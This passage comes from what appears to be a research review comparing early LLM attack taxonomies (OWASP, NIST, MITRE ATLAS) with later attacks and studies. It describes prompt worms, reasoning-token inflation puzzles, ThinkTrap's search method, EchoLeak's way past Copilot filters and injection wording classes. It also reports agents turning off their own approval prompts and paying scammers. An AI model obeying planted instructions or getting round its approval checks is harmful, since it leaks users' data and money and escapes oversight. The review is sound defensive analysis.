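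Having to copy itself also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks the model's output for suspicious similarities to its input. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases.

Cohen and colleagues ran all their Morris II experiments on an application they had built themselves, to avoid releasing a worm. By 2026 other researchers were testing worms on systems closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports infections passing between autonomous agents in a production-scale ecosystem. It criticizes earlier worms for working only in "toy sandboxes" and spreading just one hop, though Cohen and colleagues did measure how Morris II performed over several hops. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads through files from one agent framework to another without any human action. The GitHub Copilot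 flaw could have been used similarly, because an attacker who could run code on a programmer's machine could plant the same instructions in other projects.

None of these studies describes a self-spreading prompt that infected systems in public use, and both 2026 worm papers cite Morris II as the precedent rather than a real outbreak. This is only moderate evidence that no outbreak has happened, because a worm that moved between private mailboxes would be hard for outsiders to see.

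### Forced overcomputation

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The company running the application pays for these reasoning tokens, which the user usually doesn't see. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed how to make a model waste reasoning tokens while still answering correctly.

The attacker puts a puzzle, with a plausible reason to solve it, into a web page or document that an assistant is likely to read. Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model produces for question q after reading outside text z. R varies from run to run, so the attacker looks for the z that maximizes the average of R without noticeably changing the answer.

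Puzzles that people find hard don't necessarily take a model the most tokens. On three reasoning models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of about 21,000 tokens, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about 8,900, and quantum problems about 1,500. Kumar and colleagues think the most effective puzzles have many small steps that a model can check, because each check gives it a chance to go back and try again. For most of their tests they used planning puzzles with states, moves and rewards. They had a second model write new variants of the puzzles that had worked best so far, and kept the ones that took the most tokens.

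In one example, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens with an ordinary article and 10,624 with a puzzle at the top of the article, and it still correctly answered that nobody has landed there. At $270 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, the puzzle would raise the cost of the answer from about 10 cents to $2.87.

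The attack increased reasoning tokens 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions. It also worked on coding agents when the puzzle was in a project's code, its introductory file or a "skill" file, which tells the agent how to do a particular task. The size of that effect is unclear, because the abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, the introduction gives 12.7 times for skill files, and one worked example shows 45 times. An agent has to trust skill files to some extent to use them, as it does with tool descriptions.

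*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes an attack on the service itself, with no planted text. It assumes that the attacker is a paying customer who sends prompts that make the model write for as long as possible. The attacker cannot see inside the model, so a search program has to judge each prompt by the length of the answer.

Since words cannot change by tiny amounts, the search represents the prompt as numbers. A 100-token prompt for a large model corresponds to about 410,000 numbers, too many to search by trial and error. Li and colleagues search over a much shorter list, z, and expand it with a fixed random matrix, A:

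E = A × z

The program converts E into the nearest real tokens, sends them to the model, measures the answer and adjusts z.

This produced very long answers from commercial models in the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. To measure the damage to other users, Li and colleagues ran their own service on 16 processors. Five malicious requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower and cut the service's output to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the service failed completely. An attacker would need far more malicious requests to slow a large provider with thousands of processors by the same amount.

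### Injections on the open web

All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses to find out what people actually plant on websites. The addresses were about half of an October 2025 collection by the public archive Common Crawl. The researchers looked for 3,963 typical phrases and checked the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, which scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

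Site owners placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Many wanted to protect their content from AI systems or detect automated visitors, and others tried to improve a company's reputation. Most of the people who placed injections were not trying to steal anything. The most common wording was a command to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers.

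The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarize pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which shows whether text belongs to a heading, a comment or a hidden field.

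However, a search for typical phrases finds mostly crude attacks. The EchoLeak email avoided mentioning AI to get past a filter, and it might have escaped this search for the same reason. The scan also covered public pages, not mailboxes or private documents, where a thief would have more to gain.

Google searched several versions of the same archive, used its Gemini model to separate real injections from discussions of them, and had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have started from a very small base. Google found pranks, advertising, a few attempts at data theft and some commands to delete the user's files, but little of the sophistication seen in published research. One site sent AI readers to a page that streams text forever, so a simple form of forced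 overcomputation was already in use outside research.

Criminals have since tried more deliberate schemes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license to fix an error, and guided them through a cryptocurrency payment. When Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, four made the payment. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models accepted the fake site as genuine, but not when they could compare it with the real one.

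### The threat and the route

By the end of 2023, a well-read developer could have known the general threat behind almost all these attacks, but would have found it much harder to anticipate how they worked in detail.

| Attack | Known or predicted by the end of 2023 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Planted text can make an assistant leak data through an image address | The gap in Copilot's link filter and the relay through Teams |
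| GitHub Copilot | Attackers could run code through a model's tools | The agent could turn off its own requests for approval |
| Encrypted instructions | A model that runs code could decrypt planted text | The stolen data posed as a decryption key |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Outside plugins can bring in weaknesses | MCP, and instructions in the text that explains a tool |
| Morris II | An email can make an assistant send copies of it | The attack waits in a message store until the assistant looks it up |
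| OverThink | Attackers could slow a model down or run up its bill | The waste occurs in hidden reasoning and the answer stays correct |

Much of the last column depends on products that did not exist in 2023, so it would be unreasonable to expect a classification from that time to describe a gap in Copilot's link filter. But OpenAI learned of the image route in April 2023 and, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, at first decided not to fix it.

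Microsoft had prepared for much of what EchoLeak did. Copilot had a filter for planted instructions, another for outside links, and a list of approved image sources, but the attackers found a way around each. Microsoft had built sensible defenses because it knew about the threat in advance, but it did not know which unusual link format to block or which of its own services would forward a request.

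Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak to five of the ten entries in OWASP's 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. The list therefore covers the attack, though they made the match in hindsight. Insecure output handling was probably the most useful of the five, because a developer who took it seriously would have examined what a browser does with an image address the model wrote.

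Ravia argues for narrower categories. Programmers have long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a memory area can hold. Naming one kind, the stack overflow, helped them develop a specific defense, a marker in memory that reveals the overflow before it does harm. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Developers could use this category to enforce a rule that an email from outside the company should not determine what happens to the company's files.

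The GitHub Copilot flaw gives more reason to think that developers could have foreseen an exact attack route. Embrace The Red writes that such flaws "should be easily caught during threat modeling", since an agent that can edit its own permissions is an obvious risk once someone lists the files it can change. Two other researchers also found the flaw and Microsoft was already tracking it, which supports this claim, although flaws often look obvious to the person who has just found them. But finding this one required knowing the design of that particular product. A general list of attacks could at most have suggested looking at permissions, as OWASP's entry on excessive agency did.

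Attacks have also become harder to describe with a single category. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into seven stages, from getting text into the model to spreading and causing the final damage. In its review of 36 studies and incidents, early attacks went through three stages and recent ones through as many as five. (The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction.) A classification could have named each stage without anticipating that attackers would combine them in one attack.

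### Reference events and grades

The reference event for theft or code execution through tools is Rehberger's plugin attack of May 2023. OWASP warned about code execution through plugins three months later, too late to be rated "named". Treating code execution as a separate family would not clearly improve OWASP's rating, because Rehberger had also reported plugins that let attackers run code. If EchoLeak were the reference event instead, OWASP would be rated "named", and so would HackAPrompt, which listed harmful calls to other software.

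Greshake and colleagues are graded "named" for theft through tools, but could arguably be graded "demonstrated", because planted text made their mock assistant send emails and fetch an attacker's commands. Either grade counts toward foresight.

For poisoned tool descriptions, the reference event is the first public attack through MCP. The protocol dates from 2024, so all seven classifications came earlier. Some older agents also read tool descriptions in ordinary language, and a 2023 attack through those descriptions would make the latest classifications ineligible.

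Under a strict reading of the rule, *AgentWorm* is a better reference event for self-spreading prompts than the more obvious choice, Morris II. Like the test by Greshake and colleagues, Morris II ran on an application that its authors had built. The choice doesn't affect the grades, because both came after all seven classifications.

For forced overcomputation, the event is the May 2023 version of the paper by Greshake and colleagues, in which Bing Chat timed out. Li and colleagues cite earlier "sponge" attacks on other kinds of neural network, but this family covers only attacks on large language models. A reader who considers hidden reasoning a different kind of target could use OverThink as the event. OWASP and HackAPrompt would then get the rating "named", while Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues would both get "absent".

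| Classification | Theft or code execution through tools | Poisoned tool descriptions | Self-spreading prompts | Forced overcomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits an assistant that forwards a mailbox | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits attack text from any source | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits a model that repeats the attack | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits an order to do endless work |
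| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Named: they suggested that an assistant could leak data by requesting a web address containing it | Implied: they showed that models obey outside text, but did not mention tool descriptions | Demonstrated: a mock assistant emailed the attack to its contacts | Label only: planted text could order wasteful work, but their February tests did not try it |
| NIST draft, March 2023 | Label only: "privacy" fits, but the draft meant data about training or the model | Label only: "integrity" fits any tampering with a model's behavior | Label only: "integrity" fits, with nothing about copying | Named: it listed inputs that make a model use far more time and energy |
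| Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | No grade: published in the month of the reference event | Absent: their patterns cover only prompts that users type | Label only: they suggested mapping kinds of malware, which include worms, onto jailbreaks | No grade: published in the month of the reference event |
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | No grade: too late | Absent: they explained failures to refuse, and a poisoned description can make ordinary requests | Absent: forwarding an email need not involve anything a model would refuse | No grade: too late |
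| OWASP, August 2023 | No grade: too late | Label only: "supply chain" covers outside plugins, but not the text describing them | Label only: "prompt injection" includes planted text, with nothing about copying | No grade: too late |
| HackAPrompt, late 2023 | No grade: too late | Label only: "malicious actions" covers the result, but not the route | Implied: it described one model writing an instruction that a second model obeys | No grade: too late |

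## 2024 to 2026: how the official lists were revised

The grades for the nine attack families depend on how one interprets old passages. OWASP, NIST and MITRE have since revised their own lists, and these revisions are a second kind of evidence. When OWASP's contributors add a heading that the 2023 list lacked, they in effect admit that the old headings did not draw enough attention to that problem.

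OWASP's list always has ten entries, so adding one requires removing another or merging two. A threat that lost its own heading may therefore still have been real.

### Three editions side by side

OWASP published the second edition of its list in November 2024, as the list for 2025, and the third in early August 2026. Two security companies, Invicti and Citadelo, describe the latest changes in separate guides, both titled *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The numbers in the table are ranks.

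| 2023 entry | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Kept, 1 | Widened to images and sound, stored memory and agents, 1 |
| 2. Insecure output handling | Renamed "improper output handling", 5 | Widened to terminals and to programs that load outside images automatically, 10 |
| 3. Training data poisoning | Widened to "data and model poisoning", 4 | Kept, 5 |
| 4. Model denial of service | Widened to "unbounded consumption", 10 | Refocused on cost, 6 |
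| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Kept, 3 | Kept, 4 |
| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | Kept, 2 | Kept, 2 |
| 7. Insecure plugin design | Dropped, partly merged into excessive agency | No entry |
| 8. Excessive agency | Widened, 6 | Kept, 3 |
| 9. Overreliance | Merged into "misinformation", 9 | Widened to wrong answers that trigger actions, 7 |
| 10. Model theft | Merged into unbounded consumption | No entry |
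| None | Added: system prompt leakage, 7 | Widened to "hidden context exposure", 8 |
| None | Added: vector and embedding weaknesses, 8 | Kept, 9 |

Seven of the ten original entries still have their own heading. That is a good result for a list that OWASP's contributors drew up within a year of ChatGPT's release, but several of those entries lasted because they were broadened. An entry that can include each new attack, as the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability can, will never look out of date.

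Excessive agency was arguably the category most ahead of its time, since it rose from eighth to third as companies gave models more tools. The 2023 text described an attack in which a malicious email causes a summarizing assistant to send spam from the user's mailbox. OWASP recommended using a plugin that can only read email, using a login that permits only reading, or having the user approve every message. Citadelo notes that the advice in 2026 is much the same.

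The advice on overuse has held up less well. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes limiting how many requests a user can make in a given time as one defense. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition treats this limit as insufficient on its own, because one request to a reasoning model can be very expensive, and it calls for spending caps and token-based limits. OverThink's puzzles, for example, multiply the cost of an answer without adding a request. A company could have known about the threat since 2023 and still have installed a defense that didn't stop this form of it.

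### New headings for known problems

The two headings added in 2024 seem to fill gaps in the 2023 list. One covers attackers extracting an application's system prompt. The other covers retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up stored text and adding it to the model's input.

Both problems were known before OWASP gave them headings. Perez and Ribeiro had measured prompt leaking in 2022. OWASP's own 2023 text described an attacker who asks a model to repeat its system prompt, and another who alters a plugin's settings to reach stores of embeddings that should be off limits.

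OWASP (2024) explained that its community had "highly requested" the entry on system prompts after supposedly secret prompts leaked, and had also asked for guidance on retrieval. Steve Wilson, who led the project, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that some form of retrieval had become the default design for companies' applications. The additions therefore reflect what companies had built by 2024 more than what OWASP had overlooked in 2023.

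In 2026 OWASP widened the entry on system prompts to cover everything the user doesn't normally see, including tool descriptions. The concern is that an attacker could read those descriptions and use them to plan a better attack. Tool poisoning is a different problem, in which the attacker writes the description. A developer who follows the entry's main advice, to keep secrets out of the hidden text, could still be open to poisoning.

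Audience and fashion also affect what gets a heading. In a newsletter on the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) described the list as an awareness document and "a top list, not an everything list". Wilson wrote there that overlaps between entries had never bothered him because he wanted to get people thinking, not build a strict taxonomy. In an earlier newsletter, OWASP (2024) set the goal of reaching readers with too much information and a short attention span. Many-shot and gradual attacks have no heading in any edition, and such readers may not need one, since these are ways of carrying out an attack that the list already ranks first.

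Commercial interest may also have affected the revision. Mello reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that the survey guiding it drew more than 100 responses, about three quarters of them from people new to the project. Wilson said that many came from young AI security companies. OWASP's press release for the 2025 list also announced eleven sponsors, most of them security vendors. There is no evidence that any sponsor bought an entry. But a company that sells protection for retrieval systems has a reason to vote for an entry on retrieval, and the published list doesn't show who voted for what.

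### Were the dropped entries false alarms?

The foresight share doesn't count false alarms, and the three entries that lost their headings are the obvious place to look for them.

OWASP's 2023 list covered two kinds of model theft. A thief could copy the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or query the model often enough to train an imitation. The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption covers imitation in some detail, because imitation requires many queries. Copying the file requires none, so it fits poorly under a heading about excessive use, although the entry still recommends controlling access to the places where companies store models.

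Model theft did occur. The references in the 2025 entry include an account of how Meta's LLaMA model leaked and a 2024 paper on stealing part of a production language model. The entry was more likely demoted because most readers of the list build applications on someone else's model, so they have no weights of their own to lose. Tenth place may have overstated the risk for them and understated it for companies that train models.

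In one of OWASP's 2023 examples of "overreliance", a model recommends a code library that doesn't exist, and a developer who trusts it installs a malicious package. The 2025 edition moved the subject to "misinformation", a term for the model's error rather than the user's trust in it. The warning proved correct. When OWASP compared its members' votes with recorded incidents in 2026, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incidents, the widest gap on the list.

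By late September 2024, the project's working page, *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), had marked the insecure plugin design entry "DEPRECATE". The page gives no reason, but it includes a general request for entry names that identify a vulnerability, which words like "insecure" don't do. The decision may not have been final. In an October newsletter, a few weeks before the entry disappeared, OWASP (2024) still wrote that the new list "reemphasized" plugin design.

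The plugin entry also described a real risk, since Rehberger had stolen email through a plugin in May 2023. According to Pillar Security, parts of the entry were merged into excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the word "extensions" for what different vendors call tools, skills or plugins. The merger left out badly written plugins, which the old entry had covered, such as one that accepts raw database commands in a single text box. A plugin can have that flaw even if it has only the permissions it needs.

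All three threats did appear. Model theft and overreliance remained in the revised lists under other headings, as did part of plugin design. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because warnings as broad as the first two were almost bound to come true somewhere.

The order of the list was a more specific prediction, and it was less accurate. Insecure output handling fell from second to fifth and then to tenth, although EchoLeak depended on this weakness. Practitioners' concerns were no better as predictions. In an undated poll on the website of the research company Gartner, 169 people chose the entries on the OWASP list that most concerned them for the immediate future. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, and excessive agency got 9%. By 2026, OWASP had ranked excessive agency third and insecure output handling last.

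Supply chain vulnerabilities were a successful prediction that falls outside the nine attack families. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that these risks were mostly theoretical when the first list came out, and that poisoned models and tainted datasets had since caused real damage. He was judging his own project and named no cases, but the supply chain entry was a forecast, unlike most of the list.

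### Votes against incidents

The first two editions relied on expert opinion. For the third, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of those incidents had enough detail to classify. A vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti concludes that the count means "the defenses are working".

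That may be right, but the count can't establish it. The number would also be low if few criminals had tried the attack, which would fit the crude and mostly unsuccessful injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. Or the databases may have recorded these attacks badly, since Wilson had told Mello that the standard format for vulnerability records was poorly suited to the risks of language models.

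Incidents are also hard to classify. Reddy and Gujral matched EchoLeak to five of OWASP's 2023 entries, and someone who had to choose one could reasonably file it under disclosure or excessive agency. Prompt injection is often how an attack begins rather than the damage it does, so a count based on damage will tend to miss it. The incident data are still an improvement, because they make it possible for the list to differ from what its voters chose, as it did on misinformation.

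### The separate list for agents

On 9 December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It covers models that choose their own steps, carry memory between sessions and act through tools, while the older list covers models as components of an application. More than a hundred people contributed, according to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*.

Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes OWASP's list for agents as built from real incidents of 2025, among them EchoLeak and the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations. The list was not meant as a forecast, but it shows which headings OWASP's contributors thought agents needed after two years of attacks. The table compares those headings with the 2023 list. The matches are judgments based on what the 2023 entries covered.

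| Agentic entry | Closest 2023 entry | New or restated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection | Restated |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Insecure plugin design, excessive agency | Restated |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency | Restated: the 2023 text warned about plugins that log in with too much authority |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Mostly restated, but agents may pick up components while running |
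| 5. Unexpected code execution | Insecure output handling | Restated |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | None | New |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | None, though the 2023 text mentioned plugins that trust each other blindly | New |
| 8. Cascading failures | None | New |
| 9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Overreliance | Mostly restated, with an attacker added |
| 10. Rogue agents | Excessive agency | Partly new |

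Six of the ten entries largely apply entries from the 2023 list to agents. The first has almost the same name as "goal hijacking", a term Perez and Ribeiro used in 2022. Tool misuse is essentially the same risk as insecure plugin design, which had lost its own heading a year earlier.

The new entries mostly concern how an attack, once it gets in, stays in memory, passes to another agent, or sets off a chain of errors. Aikido notes in its summary of the list that agents reuse memory across sessions and even across customers. The 2023 list dealt mainly with a single application at a single moment, which fits OWASP's grades of "label only" at best for memory poisoning and self-spreading prompts.

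But Greshake and colleagues had already covered what OWASP's list left out, both memory and spread between agents. OWASP's contributors knew the paper, because their October 2023 text cites it under prompt injection. They seem to have taken from it that attackers can get in through planted text, but left out that the text could then reach memory and other agents. Memory poisoning did not get a heading in any of OWASP's top tens until December 2025, 34 months after Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it and 19 months after Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT.

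### NIST and MITRE

NIST made smaller changes. Its March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 kept the structure of the January 2024 edition, renamed the objective "abuse" to "misuse", and gave agent security its own short section. The structure already had a branch for indirect prompt injection, where NIST could place attacks through email or tools.

MITRE ATLAS added a group of techniques for agents in the autumn of 2025, including poisoning an agent's context and stored memory. That was roughly a year and a half after Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, and about two and a half years after Atkins and colleagues planted false memories in BlenderBot 2. The delay matters to a company that uses ATLAS as its checklist, because ChatGPT's memory was in wide use for about a year before ATLAS included an attack on it. The delay doesn't measure MITRE's foresight, because ATLAS was never meant to predict attacks.

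## 2026: what large collections of attacks show about the old categories

OWASP, NIST and MITRE revise their lists through discussion and, in OWASP's case, a vote. Two 2026 studies instead tested categories by counting. In May, Iyer and colleagues, four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted the attacks in 932 papers into one catalogue. In October, Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 existing classifications with their own six-class scheme, PIAtlas. Both teams found that their categories covered nearly everything they had collected. The categories of 2022 and 2023 may not have done as well.

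### From 932 papers to 2,521 attacks

Iyer and colleagues took their papers from a database of language model vulnerabilities kept by Promptfoo. They gave each paper to Gemini 3.1 Pro and told it to list every named attack that works through a model's inputs, leaving out attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 distinct attacks, which they call attack groups. Gemini then placed almost all of these in a tree of 507 categories that the researchers had designed.

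They also arranged the categories in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting harmful answers ("safety bypass"), taking over a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. They adapted these from STRIDE, an older checklist of threats to software. The six columns are the defenses that an attack gets around, such as input filters.

Experts judged 184 of 200 sampled placements (92%) correct, but two experts working separately chose the same one of the 507 categories for only 70% of attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini agreed on the exact category for 63% of attacks and on which of the four broad targets applied for 94.5%. The study is therefore much better evidence for broad trends than for any single category.

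An expert also read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in them. Gemini had identified 76 of these, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. Gemini may therefore have undercounted new attacks, although a paper's main attack is probably hard to overlook.

Only three of the papers in which Gemini found attacks date from the first half of 2023, the period that matters most here, when Greshake and colleagues, NIST, and Liu and colleagues published. Of 100 attributions checked, 14 were wrong. Many of these errors involved attacks that had started in online communities but were credited to the first academic paper about them, so any history built from papers will tend to date such attacks too late.

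### How new the new attacks were

The table shows how many of the attacks in each half-year were new. The last column is calculated from the study's counts. Collection ended on 10 April 2026, so the final row covers little more than three months.

| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | Presented as new | Share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
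| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The share of new attacks is a share of all mentions, so it falls whenever papers discuss more old attacks. The average paper mentioned six attacks in late 2023 and eight a year later, which accounts for about half of the drop. The number of new attacks per paper changed much less, so the shares exaggerate how far the field ran short of ideas in 2024 and then recovered.

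Iyer and colleagues' data don't show, as the team concludes, that about a fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy". They told Gemini to mark an attack as novel if the paper presented it as its own contribution, which could be a small variation on a known attack. After corrections, 1,133 of the 2,521 attacks counted as novel. That is more than twice the number of categories, so many of them must share a category. For example, the category for computed disturbances in images holds 126 attacks, 40 of which counted as novel.

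Of the collected items, 161 (6.4%) fitted none of the categories. The researchers reviewed these by hand and dropped them, mostly because they were not attacks or were outside the study's scope. They found about eight borderline cases and none that needed a new category. This is a good result for their own category tree, but they had used the same papers to help design it, and they added two categories after the sorting. The result is little evidence of how well a list from 2023 would cover the same attacks.

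### From harmful answers to hijacked tools

The attacker's target changed more clearly. In late 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks tried to get harmful answers from the model. By early 2026 that share had fallen to 74%, while the share that tried to take over a system or its tools had risen from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew for all four targets, but attacks seeking harmful answers grew more slowly than the others.

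A classification built by counting the published attacks of late 2023 would therefore have been almost entirely about jailbreaks. The threat groups that Greshake and colleagues proposed months earlier matched the research of 2026 more closely.

Like the study's other counts, these shares reflect researchers' attention. Public tests have been slow to cover what researchers study. Iyer and colleagues found that six well-known test suites together covered at most six of the grid's 24 combinations of target and defense. None included attacks that slow a service down or raise its costs, such as OverThink's puzzles.

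### The 106 empty categories

The papers contained no attacks in 106 of the 507 categories. Iyer and colleagues added these categories from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. One covers instructions hidden in calendar invitations.

The list could become the forward test that the early classifications never had. Someone could freeze it as it stood in 2026, wait a few years and count how many of the categories researchers or criminals had filled. Dividing that number by 106 would also account for false alarms, which the foresight share leaves out.

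A fair test of the list as a forecast would include only the categories that came from reasoning, not those based on attacks that someone had already carried out. The paper does not separate the two. In one place the researchers say that the attacks are either documented or "derivable from threat-model reasoning", but in an appendix they call all of them documented. The calendar category probably describes an attack that had already been carried out, since Damianakis and Psounis found a calendar-invitation attack among the examples in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which also dates from 2026.

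The tester would also have to decide in advance how to file attacks. The grid has no category for stealing information through planted text, although EchoLeak did that in 2025 and two of the test suites include such attacks. Iyer and colleagues instead put 45 of the 49 categories of attacks through planted text under system takeover. A square in the grid can therefore be empty because of how attacks were filed, even if someone has tried the attack.

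### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis wanted the classes in PIAtlas to stay the same while products changed. They imagined an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Keeping that request fixed, they asked which other parts of the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They found six, one for each class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | How this might look with the meeting notes |
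|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The text cancels the assistant's earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The text imitates a system message or a tool's output |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | The text is in code or another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The text claims that a manager needs the notes urgently |
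| Scenario framing | The situation or role | The text says that the assistant is taking part in a test |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The text forbids the assistant to refuse or ask questions |

An attack can belong to several classes at once. By design, the scheme leaves out the attack's goal, how the attacker found the wording, and how the text reached the model, including the channel it came through.

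They then went through 44 classifications and sets of labels published between 2022 and September 2026, with 1,488 categories in all. At least one of the six classes fitted 779 of these categories. The other 709 described goals, delivery or something else outside the scheme, and none of them required a seventh class.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules make a seventh class very hard to justify. Every injection gives an instruction, so text that fits none of the other five classes counts as instruction manipulation. A new class would have to work through a part of the text that the six do not cover, appear in at least three independent sources, and call for a different kind of defense. These rules sensibly keep the classification tidy, but under them a single unusual attack can never be evidence against it.

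### A trick that most schemes left out

Only eight of the 29 schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main table have a category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS has one, but the current NIST and OWASP schemes do not.

Only some of the early work covered structural spoofing. The separator characters that Perez and Ribeiro tested in 2022 are an example, because they suggest that a new section of the prompt has begun. The HackAPrompt list includes a faked end to the model's answer. Greshake and colleagues used such tricks in their example prompts without naming them as a category, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues had anything similar.

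To see how often attackers use each class, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen test suites and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition. Contestants wrote emails to hijack a simulated assistant protected by filters and other defenses, and could change their approach when an attempt failed.

| Class | Test suites | Competition |
|---|---|---|
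| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis labeled 300 of the templates without seeing Claude's labels. Correcting for the differences between their labels lowers obfuscation in the competition to 63% and social engineering to 59%, and leaves structural spoofing at 76%. No one else checked the labels.

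The figures for the test suites depend heavily on one of them, Agent Security Bench, which supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five wordings with 400 tool names. It contains almost no obfuscation or social engineering. Without it, social engineering would appear in about 52% of the test templates, and most of the gap for social engineering would disappear. Structural spoofing would appear in about 32% and obfuscation in about 9%, so the gaps for those two would remain large.

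The competition shows what people tried against a defended system, but only 1.4% of all distinct submissions achieved their goal. The sample also over-represents emails that made the assistant use its email tool, and other competitions might give different results. Still, three quarters of the sampled templates imitated a trusted source, and most published schemes have no heading for that.

Scenario framing, by contrast, became less common. Nearly all the jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023 relied on pretending, which PIAtlas counts as scenario framing. Those prompts had to overcome a model's refusals, whereas contestants in LLMail-Inject only had to get an ordinary-looking action past the defenses. The old category is still valid, but developers could learn very little about attacks on an email assistant from how often it appeared on a jailbreak website.

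### Thirteen incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also analyzed thirteen attacks on real products, all disclosed by researchers between 2024 and 2026. None used more than three of the six classes. All used instruction manipulation, five used structural spoofing, and each of the other four classes appeared once or twice.

The wording was often plain, and the clever part was getting the text in or the data out:

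- In August 2025, researchers at Brave took over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, with an ordinary instruction behind a Reddit spoiler tag.
- In October 2025, NeuralTrust found that ChatGPT's Atlas browser would treat a malformed web address as a request from the user.
- The same month, Legit Security described CamoLeak, in which a hidden comment made GitHub Copilot Chat send out private data one character at a time through the addresses of images.
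- In March 2026, Oasis Security showed that a link could open Claude with a message already filled in, part of which the user could not see.

Thirteen incidents are too few for reliable percentages, and most involved models with tools. But Damianakis and Psounis themselves say that delivery was the decisive trick in many of them, and PIAtlas leaves delivery out. The wording of the EchoLeak email, for example, combined only a disguised instruction and a pretext.

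### Old mechanisms or elastic categories

Attackers may keep recombining a few old mechanisms, in which case the early categories were already close to sufficient. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make this case for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, arguing that most new ones reuse a common set of skills. They report that they can reconstruct held-back attacks from these skills, and that a model trained on varied combinations of the skills resists unseen jailbreaks much better.

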